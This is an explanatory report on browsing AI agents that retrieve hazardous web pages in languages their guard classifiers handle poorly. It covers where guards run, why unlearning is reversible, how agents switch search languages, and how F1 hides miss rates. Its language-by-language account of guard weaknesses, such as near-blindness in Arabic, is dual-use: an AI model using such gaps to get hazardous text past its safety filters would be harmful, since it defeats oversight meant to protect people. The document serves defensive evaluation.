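# Browsing agents and hazardous web pages in languages that safety classifiers handle poorly

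## How browsing agents read pages and how hazard filters screen them

A browsing agent is a language model that can search the web, open pages and use their content in its answers. Companies build such agents into search assistants, research tools and customer support. Some pages an agent can open are hazardous, meaning their content would materially help a person cause serious harm. Developers often run a second, usually smaller language model, called a guard model, to keep that content from the agent or its user. The guard model labels text safe or unsafe, and the system blocks text labeled unsafe.

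The guard model and the reader model (the language model inside the agent, which reads the page and writes the answer) may differ in the languages they handle well. A reader model might understand a hazardous page in Swahili that a guard trained mostly on English and Chinese lets through. Judging how often that happens requires some background on where a model gets its information, where in the agent a guard can run, and how researchers score guards.

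### Why removing knowledge from the weights is not enough

A language model draws on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. The context is the text the model is currently processing, which includes the request, the conversation so far and any documents the system has added, such as a retrieved web page.

Weight-level knowledge removal aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights. A developer can filter documents about a dangerous topic out of the training data, or apply unlearning to a model that has already trained on them. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, gives the usual formulation of unlearning, in which the developer picks a forget set, whose influence the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should perform as well as before, and then adjusts the weights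 to meet both goals. Removal is appealing because users can sometimes get around a model's trained refusals, but they could not extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

*ConceptGuard* cites evidence that current unlearning methods may only obscure knowledge rather than delete it, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that further training can rapidly undo unlearning. Filtering the training data is harder to undo. Glarou and Jaggi strengthened it by also suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. With both methods, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) of medical text as with filtering alone to bring the one-billion-parameter model to an unfiltered model's level on such text.

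*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that filtering training data can limit a model's hazardous knowledge. It trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology useful for both medicine and weapons. The strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew much less of the targeted biology and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted relearning the biology during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Filtering the training data does not, however, keep hazardous text out of the pages a browsing agent reads into its context.

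The researchers then gave the models the missing information. They had another language model write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. In the closed-book condition, the models got only the question. In the open-book condition, they also got the abstract, and the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. A reader model with a retrieved page in its context is in much the same position as the models in the open-book condition. The test was limited because the models were small, had no instruction training and only had to pick an answer out of a short passage. But there is little reason to expect a larger model to be worse at using a text it has just received.

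*UnUnlearning* (2024) makes the same point in principle, arguing that once a suitable prompt reintroduces the removed knowledge, an unlearned model gives about the same outputs on that material as the original model did. This applies even to exact unlearning, which leaves a model as though it had never trained on the material.

There are partial exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit-breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Models trained this way resisted answering even with the abstract in the context. None of the defences worked against fine-tuning combined with relevant text in the context, though an outsider can only fine-tune a model whose weights are available. Some unlearning can also weaken a model's use of information in its context as a side effect, according to *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025). That paper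 treats the effect as a defect and proposes a way to restore the lost ability, which products that answer from retrieved documents depend on.

O'Brien and colleagues themselves raise the objection that if a search tool can find the material, the model adds little because a person could use the same tool directly. This objection is much weaker when the page is in a language that the person cannot read and would not have searched in.

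### One retrieval, from request to answer

*The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes browsing as a loop in which the agent observes a page, reasons about the next step, acts, and observes the result. In a harmless example, a user asks in English how farmers in Tanzania keep stored maize free of insects. The reader model first decides whether to use its retrieval tool. The share of requests for which it does so is the tool-call rate, which some papers call tool admission. If the model uses the tool, it writes a search query, perhaps in English or Swahili. The search engine returns a list of results, and the agent picks one and fetches the page.

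Software then converts the page into a form the model can process. Most agents extract text from the page's underlying structure, and some analyse a screenshot. The software adds the result to the model's context alongside the request. The reader model can then search again, open another page or write its answer.

If the agent answers an English request in English using a Swahili page, the request and answer languages are English and the page language is Swahili. The reader model has used the Swahili text to write English without a separate translation step, a process called internal translation.

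In some products, the user or the application supplies the page address, so there is no search query or list of results. Many experiments do the same so that researchers can hold the page fixed while they vary something else.

A guard model can run at four points along this path, and its position determines which text it has to classify, and therefore which language.

| Position of the guard | Text the guard receives | Language of that text |
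| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the reader model starts | The user's request | Request language |
| At the tool call | The search query or page address | The reader model's choice, for a query |
| At the tool's response (page screening) | The text of the retrieved page | Page language |
| After the reader model finishes (answer screening) | The answer, before the user sees it | Answer language |

In the maize example, page screening is the only check that is certain to involve Swahili. A guard on the request and the answer would work only in English, even when the answer draws on a Swahili page. This is an advantage because the guard probably handles English best, but by the time it checks the answer, the reader model has already processed the page.

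A given product may not screen pages at all. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its guardrail software, includes checks on retrieved documents but describes checks on input and output as the most common. OpenAI offers developers tool guardrails, which examine the arguments or results of a tool call. In Microsoft's Foundry platform, checks on tool calls and tool responses are preview features for agents, and they run only if the operator has configured them. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a violence filter on the user's input and the final output but none on its tools, so the content a tool returns is not scanned for violence, whatever its language.

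In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) divide retrieval into four stages: query formulation, document retrieval, context augmentation (adding the document to the context) and response generation. They observe that research on defences has concentrated on the first and last stages.

### How a guard model classifies text

Most current guards are themselves language models. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, introduced a design in which the guard's input has four parts: a written policy with numbered categories of forbidden content, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the agent's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. The guard then generates the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the categories it violates.

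A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a guard model's probability of "unsafe" as the first token serves as a risk score. A text that scores 0.4 passes if the threshold is 0.5. An operator who lowers the threshold to 0.3 blocks that text, along with many harmless texts that score between 0.3 and 0.5. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a coarser adjustment, in which a third label, "controversial", counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

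A guard is limited by its policy and its examples. The first Llama Guard put biological agents and chemical weapons in the same category as guns, and 166 of the 13,997 labelled prompts used to build it fell into that category. Inan and colleagues also designed it for prompts and responses in a conversation, not for long web pages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding harmless retrieved documents to a guard's input flipped about 11% of verdicts on requests and 8% on answers.

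Safety classifiers usually cover fewer languages well than they appear to. Microsoft says it trained and tested its content classifiers specifically in eight languages (English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese) and that quality may vary in others. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but thirteen languages account for about 94% of its training data, and Chinese and English alone for almost half.

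Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) conclude in *TWGuard* that a guard's support for a language does not guarantee reliable verdicts everywhere people write it. They adapted a guard to the Mandarin of Taiwan and give the example of a word that commonly means "daughter-in-law" there but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions.

### Recall, miss rate, false-positive rate and F1

Suppose a test set contains 100 hazardous pages and 900 harmless ones, and the guard flags 80 of the hazardous pages and 45 of the harmless ones.

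- Recall is the share of hazardous texts that the guard flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- The miss rate is one minus recall, here 20%. Some papers call it the false-negative rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the guard flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hazardous: 80 out of 125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

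F1 is a poor guide to how much hazardous text gets past a guard. Papers on guards often report it alone, though, and *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests guards on prompts, reasoning and answers, describes it as a reliable indicator of correct safety judgments. A second guard that flagged 56 of the 100 hazardous pages and raised 2 false alarms would also have an F1 of about 0.71, but its miss rate would be 44%, more than double the first guard's.

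F1 also depends on the proportion of hazardous pages in the test set. With 9,000 more harmless pages in the example and the same recall and false-positive rate, the first guard would flag 495 harmless pages in total, and its precision would drop to 14% and its F1 to 0.24. Hazardous pages are surely much rarer on the web than in most test sets, so an F1 from a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to performance in daily use. The miss rate and the false-positive rate do not depend on this proportion, but they can change when pages are harder or easier to classify or are in another language.

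### What makes a language low-resource

In this field, a low-resource language is generally one with little text available for training models, but *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found no agreed definition in the 150 research papers it examined that use the term. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but the kind of data varied (labelled examples, digitised text or online text), and some papers instead used the number of native speakers, trained linguists or software tools.

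Under a data criterion, a language is low-resource if little text data exists for it, regardless of how many people speak it. Quechua, for example, has millions of speakers, but researchers still class it as low-resource. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) groups languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data exists for them. Its low-resource group includes about 94% of the world's languages, with some 1.2 billion speakers. Bengali is only in the middle group, although it is one of the most widely spoken languages in the world.

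Researchers often judge how well resourced a language is by its share of a large web corpus. *mT5* (2020), a paper on a multilingual language model, introduced the corpus mC4, which holds 6.3 trillion tokens from 6.6 billion pages, including 2.733 trillion tokens of English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) uses mC4 to divide the languages in its experiments into two groups. The higher-resource group is Chinese (39 billion tokens) and Hindi (24 billion), and the lower-resource group is Swahili (1.0 billion), Haitian Creole (0.2 billion), Lao (0.1 billion) and Igbo (0.09 billion). mC4 has about 30,000 times as much English text as Igbo text.

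These figures describe the public web in 2020 or earlier, and they don't show what a present-day model trained on. Nawal and colleagues say that the amount of training data per language is unknown for the models they tested. A model's training mixture can also differ greatly from its source corpus. mT5's developers deliberately evened out the language mixture, which cut English from about 43% of the tokens in the mC4 corpus to 5.67% of the training data and raised Swahili from under 0.02% to 0.50%. A reader model and its guard may well have trained on different mixtures, so the size of a language's corpus doesn't show whether either model handles that language well.

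A hazardous page in such a language can do harm through an agent that relies on page screening only if the agent reaches the page, the guard misses it, the reader model understands it, and the model uses it in the answer. Each of these four steps applies only to the pages that got past the previous one.

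## Which foreign-language pages an agent reaches

A browsing agent can reach a page in another language in three ways. The user may write the request in that language. The agent may choose to search in that language, whatever language the user wrote in. Or the search engine may return the page for an ordinary English query.

### What the operator can see

An operator can see Swahili in the request log if the user writes in it, or in the tool-call log if the agent searches in it. But when an English query returns a Swahili page, the only Swahili text may be in the tool's response, which the operator has to record and check separately.

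Search engines return some pages in languages other than the query's. Google chooses the language of its results from several signals, including the language of the query, the user's display, browser and location settings, and whether content in another language would help. According to its help page, such content often helps in multilingual places, especially when too little on the subject is available in the query's language. This shortage is likely for narrow technical questions.

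Search results may also hide a page's language. According to Google's documentation for website owners, Google Search sometimes translates a result's title and snippet into the language of the query. This feature is meant for people, and a search service built for agents may not pass the translations on. If it does, the reader model and anyone checking the log will see an English title above the address of a page in another language.

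An operator could detect foreign-language pages, however the agent reached them, by running a language identifier on the extracted text of every fetched page. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one such tool, fastText, to label the language of agents' search queries. The tool recognises 176 languages, and its developers report about 96.5% accuracy on their own test, though short queries and low-resource languages may well be harder.

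### Requests in other languages often lead to English pages

A request in Hindi often brings up English pages. The 2026 paper *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* examined the sources that chatbots cited for questions about news from several regions, most of them non-English. Nine of the ten most-cited domains were primarily in English. English Wikipedia was the top source for Hindi questions. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for the most-cited Russian-language outlet.

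Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, studied a wider range of languages. In June and July 2026, their annotators asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview three mental health questions in English and six other languages. They recorded every page the products cited, over 90 responses per language. The average response cited 12.3 sources in English, 11.2 in Spanish and 7.1 in Twi, a language of Ghana. ChatGPT cited nothing in 33% of its Twi responses and 23% of its Japanese ones, so the amount of text in a language does not fully explain the shortfall.

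Nguyen and colleagues judged a page's language from its address. Only 2.5% of the citations for Twi requests were on a national domain. The share rose to 37.6% when they also counted addresses with another sign of the language, such as a language code in the path. For Spanish, it rose from 11.3% to 46.2%, largely because of Spanish pages on United States government sites. For both languages, most citations still had neither sign. Some of those pages may have been in the user's language anyway, which is one more reason to log the language of the text itself.

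So the number of requests in a language is a poor estimate of the number of pages in that language. The request language still affects exposure, partly because models call their retrieval tool more often for non-English requests, as Nawal and colleagues found.

*MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents are worse at finding information when asked in Portuguese instead of English. It used 52 questions in parallel English and Portuguese versions, each needing information about several people, works or organisations, and scored the answers of 14 models against a checklist. The models ran either alone or with helper agents. The results show no general penalty for a language as well resourced as Portuguese. Eight of the 14 models scored higher in Portuguese than in English when running alone. From English to Portuguese, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82.8% to 73.3% and Gemini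 2.5 Pro with helpers fell from 70.1% to 59.8%, while GPT-4.1 with helpers rose from 77.9% to 82.5%.

Almeida and colleagues suggest that some models may translate Portuguese questions into English before searching, which works as long as English sources are good enough. They did not measure this. If it is common, the guard mainly checks English pages for many non-English requests.

### Agents do switch languages, though often to the wrong one

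CocoonBench provides the most direct evidence on the agent's choice of search language. Zeng and colleagues built its 200 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things, so that no single language would be enough. In one example, two clues lead to the same town. One involves a church whose name is listed in Wikidata only in French, and the other involves a man whose name is listed only in Serbian. The question describes both without naming them, so the agent has to work out which languages to search in.

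Each question came in three versions: English, Chinese, and a language connected with one of the clues. All agents used the same tools and Google search. Averaged over the three versions, accuracy ranged from 33.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers then went through the search records of the failed runs and found the first point at which each went wrong:

| Where the run first failed | Share of classifiable failures |
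| --- | --- |
| The agent stayed in the language of the prompt, or got no further than English | about 6% |
| It switched, but only to languages that did not help | 22% |
| It searched in some of the needed languages but not all | 38% |
| It covered the needed languages but did not find all the evidence | 32% |
| The answer appeared in its results, and it still answered wrongly | 2% |

Agents therefore change search language without being told which one to use, but they are much worse at choosing the right one. When the prompt was in a language connected with one clue, 34% of failures came from following the wrong languages, compared with 14% for English prompts and 17% for Chinese. These prompts also led more agents to search in all the needed languages, but accuracy hardly changed.

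Agents still often searched in English after switching to one of the needed languages. English made up 33.5% of later queries in successful runs and 40.9% in failed runs.

These rates probably overstate how often agents switch languages in normal use, because Zeng and colleagues designed the questions to require a language other than English, while most everyday questions can be answered well in English. The study also provides little evidence about the languages that are hardest for a guard. Most of its 33 clue languages are European, the most common is Lithuanian, and none is from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia.

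Page screening might encourage agents to switch languages. CocoonBench agents turned to other languages when they had too little evidence in English, and a guard that blocks the English pages on a subject creates the same shortage. This is speculation, but an operator could check it by comparing the languages of an agent's queries before and after a blocked page.

Researchers are also training agents to choose better which language to search in. In *MARS*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate document collections in different languages and let it pick a language and write a search command at each step. They rewarded correct answers, with extra reward when the model avoided repeated searches or reused a name it had found in the documents. On questions in eight languages seen in training, their nine-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 40.6% of the time, against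 37.1% for the best competing method. On five languages absent from training, the figures were 37.6% and 35.6%.

Names were a large part of the difficulty. When the model relied on its own translation of a name, 32.2% of searches returned nothing. Reusing forms of the name found in the documents cut this to 24.3%. The search tool in this experiment matched exact strings, and a web search engine would tolerate more variation in spelling. Still, an agent that can read a language well may fail to find pages in it because their authors spell a name differently. As training removes that obstacle, the share of foreign-language pages in agents' contexts should grow.

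### The same document is harder to find in another language

Comparing languages fairly requires the same questions and documents. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) came close by keeping 830 difficult questions in English and translating the documents that contain the answers. They used GPT-5.4 to translate into 11 languages, and human experts checked 200 documents in each language. The agents searched this fixed collection instead of the live web.

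In one setting, each question's supporting documents were all in one language, which varied by question. The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found 53.8% of the supporting documents, compared with 72.8% in the original English collection. Its accuracy fell from 64.7% to 42.3%, and its searches per question rose from 28.5 to 34.9.

Those figures are for a search tool that compares texts by meaning, using a multilingual model. With a tool that matches keywords, the same agent found 18.5% of the documents, down from 51.1%. English keywords rarely occur in a Yoruba document, so an agent with such a tool is less likely to reach foreign-language pages.

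Lu and colleagues broke the results down by language for a smaller agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using the meaning-based tool:

| Language of the documents | Supporting documents found | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English (untranslated) | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Spanish | 39.9% | 21.7% |
| German | 37.0% | 27.5% |
| French | 35.2% | 26.1% |
| Portuguese | 29.4% | 23.2% |
| Chinese | 27.9% | 15.7% |
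| Swahili | 23.7% | 17.4% |
| Wolof | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| Korean | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| Yoruba | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| Zulu | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| Japanese | 12.3% | 4.3% |

The agent found 18.0% of the documents in the four African languages on average, against 28.5% in the seven better-resourced ones. But it found fewer in Japanese than in Swahili or Wolof, so the amount of text in a language is only a rough guide to how easily an agent can find its pages. Each language had only about 70 different questions, so the order of neighbouring rows means little.

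Searching caused most of the performance loss in low-resource languages. When the agent received the documents directly, it answered almost as well in those languages as in the others, so poor search currently keeps out many pages that the reader model could use. This accidental protection will shrink as search tools improve.

In the experiment, each translated document replaced its English original in the collection, so the agent could find only the translation. On the open web, there is usually an English page on the same subject, and it will often rank higher for an English query. The agent's chance of reaching a particular Swahili page may therefore be well below the figure in the table, unless the page has information that English pages lack or the guard has blocked the English pages.

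### Why other low scores show less about language

Several benchmarks report low scores outside English, but in most of them the tasks changed along with the language, so language alone may not explain the gap.

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 hand-written questions about Korean subjects, which native speakers checked. GPT-5.5 answered 45.67% correctly, compared with a reported 84.4% on BrowseComp, the English benchmark that inspired the design. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 30.00% on the Korean questions and 83.4% on BrowseComp. The gaps are large, but the two benchmarks use different questions, and *K-BrowseComp* allowed each agent only ten searches per question. Some agents found the right Korean pages and then lost track of the conditions the answer had to meet, which is more a problem with reasoning than with finding pages.

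*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, October 2026) contains 423 questions written from scratch by fluent speakers of 13 languages. The best agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved 31.68%. Models failed most often on German and Indonesian, and Vietnamese was the easiest of the three languages in which people also took the test. German has plenty of text, so a shortage of it is unlikely to explain the failures there, and Aji and colleagues warn that the questions may just be harder in some languages. About 64% of the questions also require something other than text, such as a video or a map. On a sample of 30 questions, native speakers with web access got 15 right and Gemini got 13, so Gemini's low overall score partly reflects questions that are hard for anyone.

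The results show how much reach depends on the search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 19.15% with its built-in search to 26.71% with Exa, an outside service, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 31.68% to 22.22%. An operator who changes search provider may change which foreign-language pages the agent sees, even with the same reader model.

Finding a page sometimes also means using a site's menus, filters and forms. For this step, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026), in *LoWAgent*, made a much cleaner comparison. They built six websites, including a shop, a forum and a railway ticket office, and ran each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic with the same code, data and tasks. The changes from English, in percentage points, were:

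| Model | English score | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −1.5 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −6.6 | −7.3 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | −10.4 | −14.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite loses few points in any of the languages. GPT-5.6 Luna nearly matches it in English but loses more than twice as many points in Amharic. All the agents started on the right website, so the test does not measure whether they would have found it through a search.

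*GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results, but they deserve little weight. An agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model, completed none of the tasks on a German and an Italian site and 2.9% on a Japanese one. It completed only 8.2% and 6.0% on two English health sites. Because the English scores are also so low, and the sites and tasks differ between languages, the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

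In the controlled tests, performance drops a lot when English questions require finding foreign-language documents. When the task is to use a foreign-language site, performance drops slightly for the best agent and much more for others. It may not drop for requests in Portuguese.

### How much technical text there is to find

The pages an agent can reach in a language are limited by what has been published in it. English dominates web corpora such as mC4, in which Swahili and Igbo have only tiny shares. Those shares count all kinds of text, and technical writing is probably even more concentrated in English. English dominates international scientific publishing, and many researchers who speak other languages publish in it.

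Web corpora can also badly understate how much text exists in a language. Chinese makes up only about 0.6% of mC4, which can hardly reflect the amount of technical text in Chinese. Corpus counts are therefore more useful for identifying languages with very little text than for ranking languages with a lot of it.

Some of the text in a low-resource language will be translated. Many of the citations that Nguyen and colleagues counted as in the user's language led to translated pages on international sites rather than to local sites. A translated page adds no new information to the web, but it can still matter for screening. If a guard blocks a hazardous English page but misses its Swahili translation, the agent can get hazardous information from the translation that it would not otherwise have had.

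This suggests that the languages safety classifiers handle worst may have little original technical text, and that most languages with a lot of it have good or intermediate coverage. For example, Microsoft tested its classifiers in eight languages, including Chinese, German, Japanese and French. Russian and Korean are more worrying because both have substantial technical literatures but neither is among the eight.

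If this inference is right, most of the hazardous pages that get past a guard may be in languages where its miss rate is only moderate. In an invented example, an agent can reach 1,000 hazardous pages in one language, where the guard misses 15%, and 20 in another, where it misses 60%. The guard would let through 150 pages in the first language and 12 in the second, but an operator who looked only at miss rates would prioritize the second.

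Even a small supply of hazardous pages can pose a significant risk, because a person seeking help with something dangerous may need only one good page. Hazardous pages also may not follow the distribution of technical text in general, because laws, moderation and local interest differ between countries.

Testing the inference would require counting technical documents by language in a recent web crawl, with originals separated from human and machine translations. The software that identifies technical documents would have to work equally well in every language, or it would undercount those in the languages at issue. The count should also include journals published in national languages, which international indexes often omit. Researchers could then compare these counts with a guard's miss rate on the same pages translated into each language. If even one language had both a large original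 technical literature and a high miss rate, the reassuring half of the inference would be unsafe to rely on.

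## Reading guard-model scores language by language

To estimate how many hazardous pages in Korean, Russian or Swahili get past a guard, an operator needs the guard's miss rate in each language. Papers usually give F1 instead, often averaged over many languages. An F1 score still limits the possible values of recall (one minus the miss rate), and one or two more facts about the test are enough for a usable estimate.

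### From F1 to recall

Let F be the F1 score for the unsafe class, written as a fraction, p the share of test texts that are hazardous, and q the guard's false-positive rate. Rearranging the definition of F1 gives:

recall = F / (2 − F) × (1 + q × (1 − p) / p)

If a guard with an F1 score of F raises no false alarms, its recall is F / (2 − F), the lowest recall that fits the score. If it flags every harmless text, its recall is that value divided by the share of test texts that are hazardous, up to a maximum of 100%. For example, an F1 of 0.80 means a recall of at least 67%. With the same F1, recall is 73% if half the test texts are hazardous and the guard flags 10% of the harmless ones.

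When a test uses the same items in several languages, the proportion of harmful items, p, is the same in all of them, so a lower F1 in one language means the guard is less accurate there. The lower score doesn't show whether the guard misses more harmful items or raises more false alarms.

### One F1, two kinds of failure

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is unusual in giving both error rates by language group. It presents two guards for user requests, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on examples in English and 46 other languages. The results for the smaller guard were:

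| Language group | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 87.1 |
| European / Semitic | 1.0% | 16.2% | 89.8 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 86.4 |
| Arabic-script | 2.0% | 22.9% | 85.9 |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% | 66.2 |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% | 66.6 |

The guard misses 5.8% of harmful Indic text. Its F1 is low, at 66.2, almost entirely because it also flags more than two thirds of the harmless prompts. Someone who saw only the F1 might wrongly guess that the guard lets through about a third of harmful text.

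Another guard could get the same score by making mostly the opposite kind of error. The English and Indic rows both imply that about 43% of the test prompts are harmful. With that share, a guard that flagged only 2% of harmless prompts but missed 49% of harmful ones would also have an F1 of 66.2.

These two guards would do very different things to a stream of texts in which hazards are rare. Suppose 10,000 texts include 100 hazardous ones:

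| Guard | Hazardous texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaloGuard 0.8B, English rates | fewer than 1 | 2,188 | 4.4% |
| HaloGuard 0.8B, Indic rates | about 6 | 6,782 | 1.4% |
| Invented guard with the same F1 as the Indic row | 49 | 198 | 20% |

No operator could run an agent that blocks two thirds of harmless pages. They would probably raise the threshold for those languages or turn the guard off, and either would let more hazardous text through. So an operator could not achieve the Indic miss rate of 5.8% in practice. Miss rates in two languages are comparable only at similar false-positive rates.

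F1 can also improve while the miss rate gets worse. With the larger HaloGuard model, the Southeast Asian F1 rises from 66.6 to 68.4 because there are fewer false alarms, but the miss rate also rises, from 8.7% to 12.0%.

The choice of English baseline also matters. In its text, *HaloGuard 1.0* compares the smaller guard's results in other languages with an English miss rate of 9.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.3%, which come from seven separate English benchmarks. On that comparison, every other language group has a lower miss rate than English and a much higher false-positive rate. Compared with the English row in the paper's table, every other group has a higher miss rate, and only the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have a much higher false-positive rate. The table's row is the better baseline because it comes from the same evaluation as the other rows.

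### Averages hide single languages

The group names in that table probably suggest a wider range of languages than was tested. The overall averages are consistent with a test on PolyGuardPrompts, a public set of about 29,000 prompt and answer pairs in 17 languages, with each language counted once. That set has only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. If the table is based on it, the guard's results in Bengali, Tamil, Vietnamese and Burmese remain unpublished, although the guard was trained on data in all four.

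The table has no scores for the guard's seven African languages (Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali), even though they make up 8.4% of the training data, the same share as the Southeast Asian languages.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives more detail on single languages. It compares Qwen3Guard with older guards on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic and harmless prompts. These are some of the F1 scores:

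| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Russian | Average of 30 others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 48.9 | 46.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 21.1 | 67.2 | 64.0 | 35.7 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 | 73.4 | 59.8 | 67.6 | 74.1 | 58.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
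| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 91.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 68.0 | 43.9 |

WildGuard is excellent in English and nearly useless in Arabic, while Llama Guard 3 is about equally weak in every language. Their average scores across all languages are still similar, at 43.9 for WildGuard and 46.6 for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard's F1 in Arabic is 17.3, which means that its recall is between 9% and 19% if at least half the Arabic prompts are harmful.

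The last column is an average, so it can hide the weakest languages, which matter most to an operator worried about poor coverage. Qwen3Guard's strict-mode score of 83.9 implies an average recall of at least 72% over the 30 languages, but it gives almost no information about the worst of them. One language could score 30 without changing the average if the other 29 scored 85.8.

Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode, which lets "controversial" text pass, lowers its score by 17 points in English, 45 in Arabic and 40 in the 30 other languages. The guard must therefore label harmful text "controversial" rather than "unsafe" much more often outside English. An operator who tested loose mode only in English would see a moderate drop and could easily miss the much larger drops elsewhere. The report's headline averages also use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, which an operator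 can't know in advance without labelled examples.

Even the overall averages differ between papers. In the Qwen Team's results on RTP-LX, Qwen3Guard 8B scores 85.0 and PolyGuard-Qwen scores 80.9. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order, with 0.79 for Qwen3Guard and 0.96 for PolyGuard-Qwen. It describes RTP-LX as covering 28 languages, whereas the Qwen Team's table covers 40, so the two papers probably used different versions of the set. An average over "RTP-LX" is hard to interpret without knowing which languages it includes.

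Guards' scores look more even across languages when they classify a model's answers. On the answers in the PolyGuard test set, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode scores 78.4 in English, 78.2 in Russian, 77.8 in Korean and 77.2 in Arabic. It averages 77.0 over eight languages that the report doesn't list separately. WildGuard's score falls from 74.5 in English to 71.5 in Russian, 65.2 in Korean and 44.4 in Arabic.

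Russian and Korean have large technical literatures, so the choice of guard matters in both. Both languages would be a concern with a guard like WildGuard, but Qwen3Guard does about as well in them as in English, and Korean is its third-largest training language. Still, an F1 of 78 can mean a recall as low as about 64%, so matching English performance may not be enough.

### Toxicity scores say little about technical hazards

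RTP-LX (RealToxicityPrompts-Language eXpanded) tests whether a guard recognises toxic language such as insults and hate speech. A technical document that would help someone cause serious harm may contain no offensive words, so a guard could score well on RTP-LX and still miss it.

*HaloGuard 1.0* leaves RTP-LX out of its evaluation because its guards are meant to detect requests for dangerous help, and swearing at a chatbot alone isn't such a request.

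The English results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* show how little a guard model's skill at detecting toxic language predicts its skill at detecting harmful requests. On RTP-LX, which tests the first skill, Llama Guard 3 scores 50.0 and ShieldGemma 27B scores 76.1. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 scores 99.0 and ShieldGemma 27B scores 57.3. Anyone who used RTP-LX to choose between them for detecting hazardous content would pick ShieldGemma, the weaker model on HarmBench.

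Differences between languages in toxicity scores might carry over to technical hazards better than the scores themselves. A guard that can hardly read Arabic will presumably fail on both toxicity and technical hazards in Arabic, so WildGuard's score of 17.3 is a warning about both. A high toxicity score is much weaker evidence that a guard can detect technical hazards, because offensive words are often enough to identify toxic text, and a guard can learn the common ones in a language without being able to follow an argument or a set of instructions in it.

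General safety benchmarks only partly solve the problem. PolyGuardPrompts spans 14 hazard categories, but its published score for each language combines them all. A guard could do well in Hindi on violence and harassment but badly on chemistry, and its combined Hindi score would barely drop if few of the items were about chemistry.

### What machine translation does to a test

Most multilingual safety tests consist largely of machine-translated English items. Translation keeps the content constant across languages, which makes comparisons cleaner, but the translated text may be easier or harder to classify than text people originally write in those languages.

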